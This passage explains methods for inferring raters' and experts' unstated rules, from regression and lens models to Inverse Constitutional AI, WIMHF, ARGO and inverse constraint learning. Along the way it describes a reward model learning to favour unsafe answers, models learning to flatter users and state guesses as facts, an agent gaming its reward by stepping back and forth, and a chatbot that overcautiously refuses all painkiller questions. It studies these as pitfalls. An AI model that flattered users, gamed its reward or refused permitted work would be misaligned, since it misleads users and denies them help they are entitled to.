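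A better test would use people who have learned a rule but may be unable to state it. Researchers could show volunteers pairs of answers and tell them only which choices were right, under a rule they never explain. Once the volunteers could judge new pairs reliably, models and human analysts would interview them. Because the researchers would know the rule, they could score what each interviewer found. As in the experiment with shock syllables, some volunteers might confidently describe the wrong rule, and a good interviewer would need to discover that.

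For now, a developer could reasonably use a language model for a first round of interviews with many raters. Korn and colleagues suggest a similar split, with people handling the sensitive and complex interviews. The prompt should tell the model that raters have rules they haven't mentioned, give it a list of topics, and forbid it to suggest answers. If a rater still can't say what she responds to, more questions may only produce a plausible guess. The developer can then study her decisions instead, as *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* does.

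## Inferring criteria from ratings

Even if a rater can't explain her choices, an analyst can search them for features that her preferred answers share and treat each feature as a possible rule. Psychologists have used this approach to study the decisions of doctors, loan officers and other decision-makers since at least 1960. Recent methods apply the same idea to preference pairs and use language models to find or describe the features.

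### Fitting weights to one person's ratings

In policy capturing, a researcher asks someone to judge a series of simulated cases that differ in known features, called cues. According to *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, the researcher then regresses the judgments on the cues to see how much each one counts. In the notation of *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, the judgment of person *i* is

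$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{i,j} X_j + \epsilon_i$$

where $X_j$ is the value of cue *j*, $\beta_{i,j}$ is the weight the person gives it, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the judgment that the *k* cues don't account for.

Suppose a developer writes eight answers to the same question about a headache, one for each combination of three features. A pharmacy rater scores each answer out of ten.

| Asks about other medicines | Gives a dose | Long | Rating |
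|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

Because the design is balanced, a feature's weight is the average rating of the four answers that have it minus the average of the four that don't. Asking about other medicines is worth 7.25 − 3.25 = 4 points, giving a dose is worth 2, and length is worth 1. With a starting value of 1.75, these weights account for 97% of the variance in the ratings (R² = 0.97), although a model with four fitted numbers will usually fit eight ratings closely.

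The developer then asks the rater to divide 100 points among the features by how much each matters to her. She gives 60 to asking, 40 to the dose and none to length. The fitted weights, converted to the same scale, are 57, 29 and 14. Her figure for asking is close to the fitted weight, but she overstates the dose. She may also be wrong about length, but the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so eight ratings are too few to tell.

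The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model adds a second regression, which predicts the true state of affairs from the same cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the example of pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides. The researcher compared their judgments with the number of months each patient survived. The lens model equation breaks down the correlation between judgment and truth, $r_a$:

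$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the truth and $R_s$ how well they predict the judgments. *G* is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and *C*, which is usually small, is the correlation between what each regression leaves unexplained. If *G* is 0.8, $R_e$ is 0.7, $R_s$ is 0.9 and *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.50. A formula that applied her weights with perfect consistency would have an $R_s$ of 1 and an accuracy of 0.56. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in earlier reviews, replacing judges with such formulas generally improved accuracy slightly.

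Annotation projects rarely have true answers to compare ratings with, so a developer can usually fit only the judge's half of the model. That half can describe the judge's rule but can't show whether the rule is good. In the Hodgkin's study, the correlation between judged severity and survival was almost zero.

Regressions often fit experts' judgments well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a few cues accounted for an average of 78% of the variance in Irish family doctors' judgments of how severe a patient's back pain was, and 71% of the variance in their judgments of the risk of future disability. The doctors gave more weight to current pain and mobility when judging severity, and more to the patient's motivation when judging future risk.

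A poor fit is harder to interpret. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat unexplained variance as a measure of inconsistency, but a rater who consistently responds to a feature missing from the list will also produce a poor fit. They also note that hundreds of studies have found these models useful even when the models don't mirror how the rater thinks. One use is to show people their own fitted weights, which helps them learn complex tasks much better than telling them how each case turned out.

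### Do people know their own weights?

In early comparisons, fitted weights did better than stated ones. In the 1979 paper *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, regression weights reproduced people's judgments more accurately than the weights those people stated. But regression has a built-in advantage if the researcher fits and tests it on the same judgments.

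In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions. In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. Their ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled how often they had looked at it, but not how much it affected their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict, without knowing how much difference it made.

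A larger study had more favourable results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Before seeing these results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were only slightly lower without them.

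Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The choosers were clearly more accurate than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. In Nisbett and Bellows's job application experiment, however, people's explanations of their own judgments were little better than outsiders' guesses.

Part of the difference may come from how earlier researchers modelled choices. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes studies of self-insight as comparing two reconstructions of a policy, one by a statistical model and one by the person, so a mismatch can mean that the statistical model was wrong. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants had combined all the attributes in a weighted sum, while the rest used shortcuts. Studies that fitted a weighted sum to everyone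 would have made some people's accurate reports look wrong.

Morris's participants had an easier task than most annotators. They saw the same nine labelled attributes each time, knew from the start to notice how they chose, and reported their weights straight afterwards. A pharmacy rater reads two pieces of free text and must work out herself which features count. The developer could make her task more like theirs by giving her a list of specific features at the end of each session and asking how much each mattered.

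### Principles proposed by a language model

The researcher in a policy-capturing study has to choose the features beforehand, so the regression can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model suggest them instead. In constitutional AI, developers give a model a list of written principles, called a constitution, to judge outputs by. The inverse method starts with the judgments and searches for a constitution that would reproduce them:

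$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that language model *M* makes when it follows constitution *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed. The search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees one preference pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and suggests several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
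2. **Cluster.** A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Deduplicate.** It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. **Select.** The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, as well as any that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top *n*.

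Suppose the developer runs this on 100 pharmacy pairs. "Prefer the answer that asks about other medicines" is relevant to 60 of them and matches the raters on 50, for a score of 40. "Prefer the answer that says 'ask your pharmacist'" is relevant to 64 and matches on 52, also for a score of 40, so the ranking gives the developer no reason to choose the criterion about other medicines over the one that rewards a phrase.

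The rule about people who take painkillers on most days might be relevant to only five pairs. It would fall below the 10% threshold even if it matched the raters on all five. The developer could lower the threshold, but a principle unrelated to the ratings has a 1 in 32 chance of matching five choices by luck, so about a dozen out of 400 candidates would do so. A rare rule needs more examples, which the developer can collect by choosing questions where it might apply.

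Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the principles, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon to raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often came close to the true principles. For a harder test, they reversed every preference in AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, so that following the constitution meant going against the language model's own judgment. With constitutions it had derived from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed preferences on new pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. With 324 pairs for deriving the constitutions and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61% and 34%.

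GPT-4o did about as well on the original preferences without a constitution as with one. High agreement on data like these is therefore weak evidence that the constitution contains the raters' rules, and a developer should always run the judge without it for comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed preferences, even with the constitutions GPT-4o had written, so low agreement can also result from the judge's limitations. When the researchers left out the testing and selection steps, performance fell on every dataset. A language model can easily produce plausible explanations of a choice, and testing them on other pairs is a large part of finding the ones that predict raters' choices.

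Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for preferences that developers might not want. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 preferences. In the table, a figure below 50% means that people tended to prefer the opposite of the principle.

| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
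|---|---|---|---|
| uses a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| is overly lengthy | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | Too few pairs | 41% | 58% |
| is overly general and vague | 30% | 27% | 26% |

The method can find patterns that interviews would miss, since few annotators would say that they prefer overly long answers. But Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle may match the annotators' choices even if the annotators weren't using it, and that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

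A later variant, *Democratic ICAI*, has language models with different personas debate each choice, then derives principles from their arguments. In experiments on creative writing, it found more nuanced preferences than the original method. A debate can add reasons that a single explanation would leave out, but these are still the personas' reasons, so they need the same testing against the raters' choices.

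### What a dataset can measure

Ratings can reveal a preference only if the answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pharmacy pair ask about other medicines, the choices can't show that raters care about that question. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a dataset's *measurable* preferences, the features that differ between paired answers, from its *expressed* preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose. A developer can find the measurable preferences before paying anyone to rate the answers.

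The WIMHF method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a limited set of features. In this study, it learned 32 features per dataset and used about four to describe each pair.

At this stage the features are only numbers. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its actual values. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the choice:

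$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer, $z_j$ is the value of feature *j*, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. This method is close to policy capturing, except that the cues come from the autoencoder and the data are choices between pairs of answers.

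Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and concentrated on five. They removed questions with objectively correct answers from all seven because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The table shows how much some features changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
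| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice without a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Across the datasets, people consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences conflicted. For example, people liked jokes on Reddit and LMArena but disliked them in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF result on clarifying questions would matter to the pharmacy developer, whose raters want the model to ask a question before giving advice. If she added their ratings to a large general dataset like HH-RLHF, the two preferences could conflict.

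The way developers generate answers also determines what raters can express. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differed more in content.

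The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance, so a developer who reads only the feature list will miss some of what a reward model can learn. In its creators' own comparison, WIMHF found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including a preference for unsafe answers in LMArena that the older method missed.

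Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore resemble the reasons people give, though people may be wrong about why they chose as they did.

WIMHF seems poorly suited to rules that depend on the question. It uses embeddings of the answers alone, because adding the question didn't improve prediction on these datasets. The pharmacy raters normally like an answer that recommends paracetamol with the correct dose, but mark it down when the person already takes painkillers most days. The regression gives each feature one weight for the whole dataset, so it would average the two cases unless the answers made the difference clear.

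### Changing the labels

The strongest preference in LMArena was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. In a safety test where random guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversals. Performance in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

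This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and people's choices, because the researchers changed the labels and saw the reward model change. It shows that training on these pairs had made the reward model favour unsafe answers, but not why the annotators chose those answers. The corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety test. To relabel the pairs, the researchers also had to decide that the model shouldn't learn the annotators' preference, which they couldn't have determined by analysing the ratings.

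Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism seems unlikely to explain this, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators' rule was probably "stay on topic", which answers that mentioned sustainability tended to break. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. To prevent this, the developer needs to add questions for which sustainability is relevant. Reversing the existing labels would be a mistake, because the annotators were right about these answers.

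### A rubric that imitates a reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, started with the reward model instead of the ratings. Their method, developed at OpenAI and called ARGO, searches for a rubric that makes an LLM judge agree with a reward model as closely as possible:

$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\ q_i(R)\big)$$

For each of *N* pairs of answers, $p_i$ is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and $q_i(R)$ is the judge's probability when it uses rubric *R*. The method tries to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the reward model gives 80%, the divergence is about 0.03 when the judge gives 70% and about 0.19 when the judge gives 50%. The judge therefore has to match how strongly the reward model prefers an answer,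 as well as which answer it prefers.

A second language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the writer to make rubrics with better agreement more likely. Before the next round, a summary of what worked and what didn't goes into the writer's prompt.

Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on the preferences of two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users put relevance and concrete results first and described such results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' rubric emphasised accuracy and following instructions exactly. It favoured short refusals and penalised claims to have done something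 the model couldn't do, such as sending an email.

A model trained on the ordinary users' preferences might therefore learn to flatter people and to state guesses as facts. But the two groups had seen different requests and answers, so the rubrics don't differ only because the groups value different things.

For ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's scores were about 76% accurate on held-out data, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, much as a formula in the lens model removes a judge's inconsistency. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they used that definition for both figures, the rubrics fitted to its scores had an advantage, so the gap doesn't show that those rubrics describe the users better.

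ARGO is more useful for finding out what a reward model has learned than what the raters meant. If the reward model has learned to reward "ask your pharmacist", a rubric that imitates it well should reward the phrase too. In one example, a reward model trained on people's judgments of web page designs preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work. The rubric ARGO derived from that model gave layout and typography more weight than working features.

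The experts' rubrics also became simpler as training went on. Early versions contained detailed caps on the score, such as a maximum of 3 for an answer with invented references. Later versions dropped most of the caps and explicit weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and accuracy rose. The simpler rubrics are easier to read, but they show less of how the judge model trades one criterion against another. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training with the edited version would reliably remove the behaviour.

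### Testing features chosen in advance

When a developer suspects that certain features matter, a regression with carefully chosen controls can be more informative than an open search. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, made by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, made by annotators with PhDs. Both groups could look at the cited sources.

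A good language model may write better answers and also cite more sources, which would make citations look more influential than they are. Hou and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed-effects model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k}\beta_k x_k + \sum_{m} u_m z_m$$

Here *p* is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer, and $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers on feature *k*. The weights $\beta_k$, which apply to all comparisons, cover citation features, answer length and how much of an answer's content is missing from the other. The terms $u_m$ vary between groups, and $z_m$ determines which of them apply to a given comparison. In SciArena the groups include the models that wrote the answers, the type of question and the subject. Giving each model its own term keeps a strong model's overall advantage from inflating the weight on citations.

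The citation features included the number of citations and their diversity, measured as $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different sources score 2, while eight citations to four sources, five of them to the same one, score 1.55. The next table shows how people's probability of choosing an answer changed, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on a feature grew by one standard deviation.

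| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not tested | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

In both datasets, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. The larger effects in ResearchQA are less convincing than the SciArena results, partly because ResearchQA had so few comparisons. Every ResearchQA pair also came from the same two models, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would partly reflect whatever else made those answers better.

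Four LLM judges had different preferences from people and from each other. On SciArena, diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with every judge. One judge, Skywork, also penalised additional citations by nearly 13 points. On ResearchQA, the judges didn't share people's strong dislike of mismatched references. An overall rate of agreement with people could hide such differences, so a developer who replaces raters with an LLM judge should also compare how much weight the judge and the raters give each feature.

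Hou and colleagues then altered reference lists in ResearchQA but left the answers unchanged. Scrambled titles and wrong dates reduced the LLM judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Incorrect past dates reduced it more than future dates, which are obviously impossible. The judges clearly responded to the references, but this pattern would be odd if they were checking whether the references were valid. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with people, so the human results remain correlations.

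According to Hou and colleagues, many rules go unstated in preference data partly because the people who collect it often think it isn't their place to tell domain experts which factors to consider, and expect the reward model to learn these factors from the experts' choices. The reward model may then learn an expert's habit of skimming along with her standards.

### Rules that ratings can't reveal

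The eight pharmacy answers had an advantage over most preference datasets because the developer made the features vary independently. Suppose she had only the two long answers that ask about other medicines, rated 6 and 9, and the two short answers that don't ask, rated 2 and 3. Together, the two features add 5 points on average, but the regression could assign all 5 to asking, all 5 to length, or any split between them, and fit equally well.

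If she had not listed the question as a feature, length would receive all 5 points and nothing in the results would look wrong. The same can happen when a language model proposes the features, if it lists the phrase but not the question. Testing on held-out data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because it only exposes patterns that fit by chance.

Some rules can't be inferred from ratings because the answers don't vary in the relevant feature. For example, the rater in the laddering interview wanted answers to mention cold and flu remedies by name. If no answer in the dataset does this, neither a regression nor a language model reading the pairs can find the rule, but an interview can, which is a reason to combine the approaches. The developer can list the features that vary in her data, compare them with the rules raters have described, and write new answers that add any missing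 variation.

Movva's and Hou's teams both point out that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. So the phrase "ask your pharmacist" belongs on the developer's list even if no rater cares about it. For each feature on the list, she needs to check whether the raters respond to it and whether the model does.

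## Inferring rules and constraints from demonstrations

Unlike a preference pair, a demonstration doesn't show what the expert rejected. If a pharmacist writes 50 sample answers about headaches and none of them recommends codeine, she may have a rule against it, or she may never have needed it. To find out which, a developer has to compare her answers with others she could have written.

Robotics researchers face the same problem when they want a robot to respect limits that nobody has programmed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but an expert takes the upper one because she knows the lower one has a lion on it. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. If it also had recordings of the expert's detour, it could infer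 that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

Inverse constraint learning turns this reasoning into a calculation. A *reward* is a number that measures how well a course of action achieves a goal, and a *constraint* is a limit on how someone may pursue that goal, such as "never recommend codeine". The researcher supplies the reward and the demonstrations, and an algorithm searches for constraints that would explain why the experts got less reward than they could have.

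### From a detour to a constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. A path $\xi$ is a sequence of situations and actions, and $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. If the constraints *C* allow the path, its probability is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

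and if they don't, it is zero. Each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Dividing by $Z(C)$, a sum over all the allowed paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood of *N* independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities:

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)+\dots+R(\xi_N)}}{Z(C)^N}$$

The numerator is the same for any constraints that allow what the experts did, so the likelihood can rise only if $Z(C)$ falls. A constraint lowers $Z(C)$ by removing paths, and removing high-reward paths lowers it most. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any path that an expert took.

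Suppose two routes lead to a goal, a short one with a reward of −2 and a long one with a reward of −3. If people may use both, the probability that someone takes the long route is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-2}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.27$$

If both routes are allowed, the likelihood that ten people all take the long one is about 0.27¹⁰, or 2 in a million. If the short route is forbidden, the likelihood is 1, because only the long one is left. The constraint therefore makes the ten demonstrations about 500,000 times as likely. It would make a single demonstration less than four times as likely.

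These figures assume that the ten demonstrations are independent. If one pharmacist writes ten answers from the same template, they provide little more evidence than one answer would, and her habit of using the template may explain them better than a rule would. The result also depends on how much people care about the reward. With rewards a tenth as large, the ten demonstrations would have a likelihood of about 6 in 10,000 even with both routes open.

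Adding a third, very long route with a reward of −8 shows when the algorithm stops.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the long route | Likelihood of ten long-route demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | About 2 in a million |
| Very long | 26.9% | About 2 in a million |
| Short | 99.3% | 94% |
| Short and very long | 100% | 100% |

Testing every combination of constraints would take too long, so the algorithm adds them one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability. It stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this stopping rule, it would go on to forbid everything that no expert had done. In the example, forbidding the short route lowers the divergence from 1.32 to 0.007. Forbidding the very long route could lower it by only another 0.007,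 far less than the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry required in their main tests. Hardly anyone would have taken that route even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is almost no evidence of whether it is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on people. They learned the reward from walks across an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm marked enough of the obstacle as off-limits to make walking through it unlikely, but it also marked three squares by mistake. In simulations, such mistakes were more common with few demonstrations and a low stopping threshold.

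The algorithm also needs every demonstration to obey the rule. If the pharmacist recommends codeine once by mistake, the algorithm can no longer infer a ban on it, even if all her other answers leave it out. A developer who uses demonstrations this way should first let the expert remove any she regrets.

### Why an expert might not use an option

An expert may leave an option unused because she can't take it. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates hard because its engine is weak. Their method treats both as constraints, but a driver with a better engine needs to obey only the speed limit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a similar problem with competent demonstrators whose robot controls force them to work in slow, separate movements. A robot that learned to avoid every quicker movement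 would copy a limitation of the controls.

The pharmacist could be limited in this way too. If the form for sample answers allows only 100 words, she may never explain that taking painkillers often can cause headaches. A model trained on her answers might then leave out the explanation, even though she would gladly have given it.

Demonstrations of several tasks can help distinguish options the expert didn't need from options that are forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever job it is doing. Someone making toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, so recordings of toast-making alone could suggest that opening it is forbidden. Recordings of the same person opening it while cleaning up would show that it is allowed. The person breaks no plates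 in either task, even when breaking them would save time, so both sets of recordings are consistent with a ban on breaking plates.

Kim and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated maze where a robot could pass through the walls but the experts never did. From demonstrations of one task, their program inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and then averaging the results didn't work either. When the program fitted one set of walls to all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right maze.

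But more tasks don't guarantee the right rule. To identify a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues would need as many different expert behaviours as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint would have to reduce the expert's reward in each case. They consider this unrealistic and settle for constraints that keep a robot safe on average in new tasks of the same kind. For the pharmacist, a rule that matters once in a thousand questions could still go undetected.

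It therefore matters which tasks the expert demonstrates. The developer needs questions for which codeine would be a tempting answer, because she would learn nothing about codeine from another 50 questions about mild headaches. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses such cases itself, picking start and goal conditions for new demonstrations to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. The developer could also ask the pharmacist whether she would ever recommend codeine, which is much easier once somebody has noticed that she never does.

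### Learning the safety margin instead of the rule

Even good demonstrations may lead to a different constraint from the one the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider someone driving through a forest without hitting a tree. She avoids the trees, and also avoids being so close to one at such a speed that she couldn't stop or turn in time. Engineers call the set of all situations from which failure is inevitable a *backward reachable tube*. The researchers proved that a driver who avoids only the trees behaves identically to one who avoids the whole tube, so we can't tell from demonstrations which constraint a driver is following. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube.

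The tube depends on the vehicle. A margin learned from a car with good brakes would be too small for a loaded lorry, although both should avoid the same trees. Anwar and colleagues did transfer a learned constraint between simulated robots with different bodies, but this was a favourable case because the constraint was a simple boundary learned from position alone.

A written answer can include a similar margin. Suppose the pharmacist sends her sample answers by letter and can't ask what else someone takes, so she lists everyone who should avoid each remedy she names. If a chatbot learns this margin from her letters, it will give long warnings to people it could have asked one short question. The developer needs to ask the pharmacist what the warnings are meant to prevent, and whether she would write them if she could talk to the person.

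### Newer methods, and the need to know the reward

Most later methods work in rounds, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, a program learns to earn as much reward as the current constraints allow. The algorithm then compares the program's behaviour with the experts', forbids something that only the program did, and starts again. The rounds end when the program behaves like the experts.

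Anwar and colleagues used a neural network to represent the constraint, which let them apply the idea to simulated robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. They also tested it on an agent that was supposed to drive around a track but earned more reward by stepping back and forth over one square. Their method learned a constraint from demonstrations of the intended laps that stopped the agent from going back and forth.

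When Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned by two simpler methods to other robots, the robots never crossed the forbidden boundary. But the constraints ruled out so much else that these robots got less reward than robots with no constraint. The constraints would have looked perfect if judged only by the number of violations. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question about painkillers will never recommend codeine, so a developer also has to check that it still gives the answers the pharmacist would give.

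In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) make small random changes to an expert's actions, predict the resulting paths, and keep those that would have earned more reward than the expert's. If the expert's path was the best one allowed, each of these higher-reward paths must break a constraint somewhere along it.

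In four simulated mazes, the regions this method marked as forbidden had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425, although it also had recordings of behaviour that might have broken the rules. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier one.

The argument depends on the expert being close to optimal, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect real experts to meet this condition exactly. In a simpler test with a related method, they estimated the position of a single boundary whose true position was −3. Their estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. They link the larger error to demonstrations that fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

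The larger obstacle to using these methods for written answers is that somebody has to know the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods take the reward as given. A pharmacist who never recommends codeine may have a firm rule against it, or she may weigh constipation and drowsiness so heavily that she always prefers another option. If a patient has tried everything else, the firm rule still excludes codeine, but the weighing may not.

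For a robot in a maze, the reward can be the distance to the goal. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer about headaches, so the developer would have to apply the reasoning more loosely. She could have a language model write answers that follow the official guideline and compare them with the pharmacist's. If a fifth of the model's answers recommend codeine and none of the pharmacist's do, the developer has reason to ask the pharmacist why. The difference doesn't prove that the pharmacist has a rule against codeine, because the model may have suggested it where it wasn't needed.

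### Guidance inferred from tutors' replies

A language model can also read the demonstrations and describe in words what the experts seem to be doing. This needs no reward formula, and a person can read and dispute the description. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this approach on mathematics tutoring, using text chats with children in first to fifth grade.

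Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had collected the chats for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. In one, a child is told that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and answers that he has ten left. The novice calls it a good try and awards a point. The teacher also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike eats.

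The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these excerpts and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking as a series of decisions. Its guidance had eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. In a second version, the researchers limited the guidance to three steps. In a third, GPT-4o wrote the guidance without seeing any conversations.

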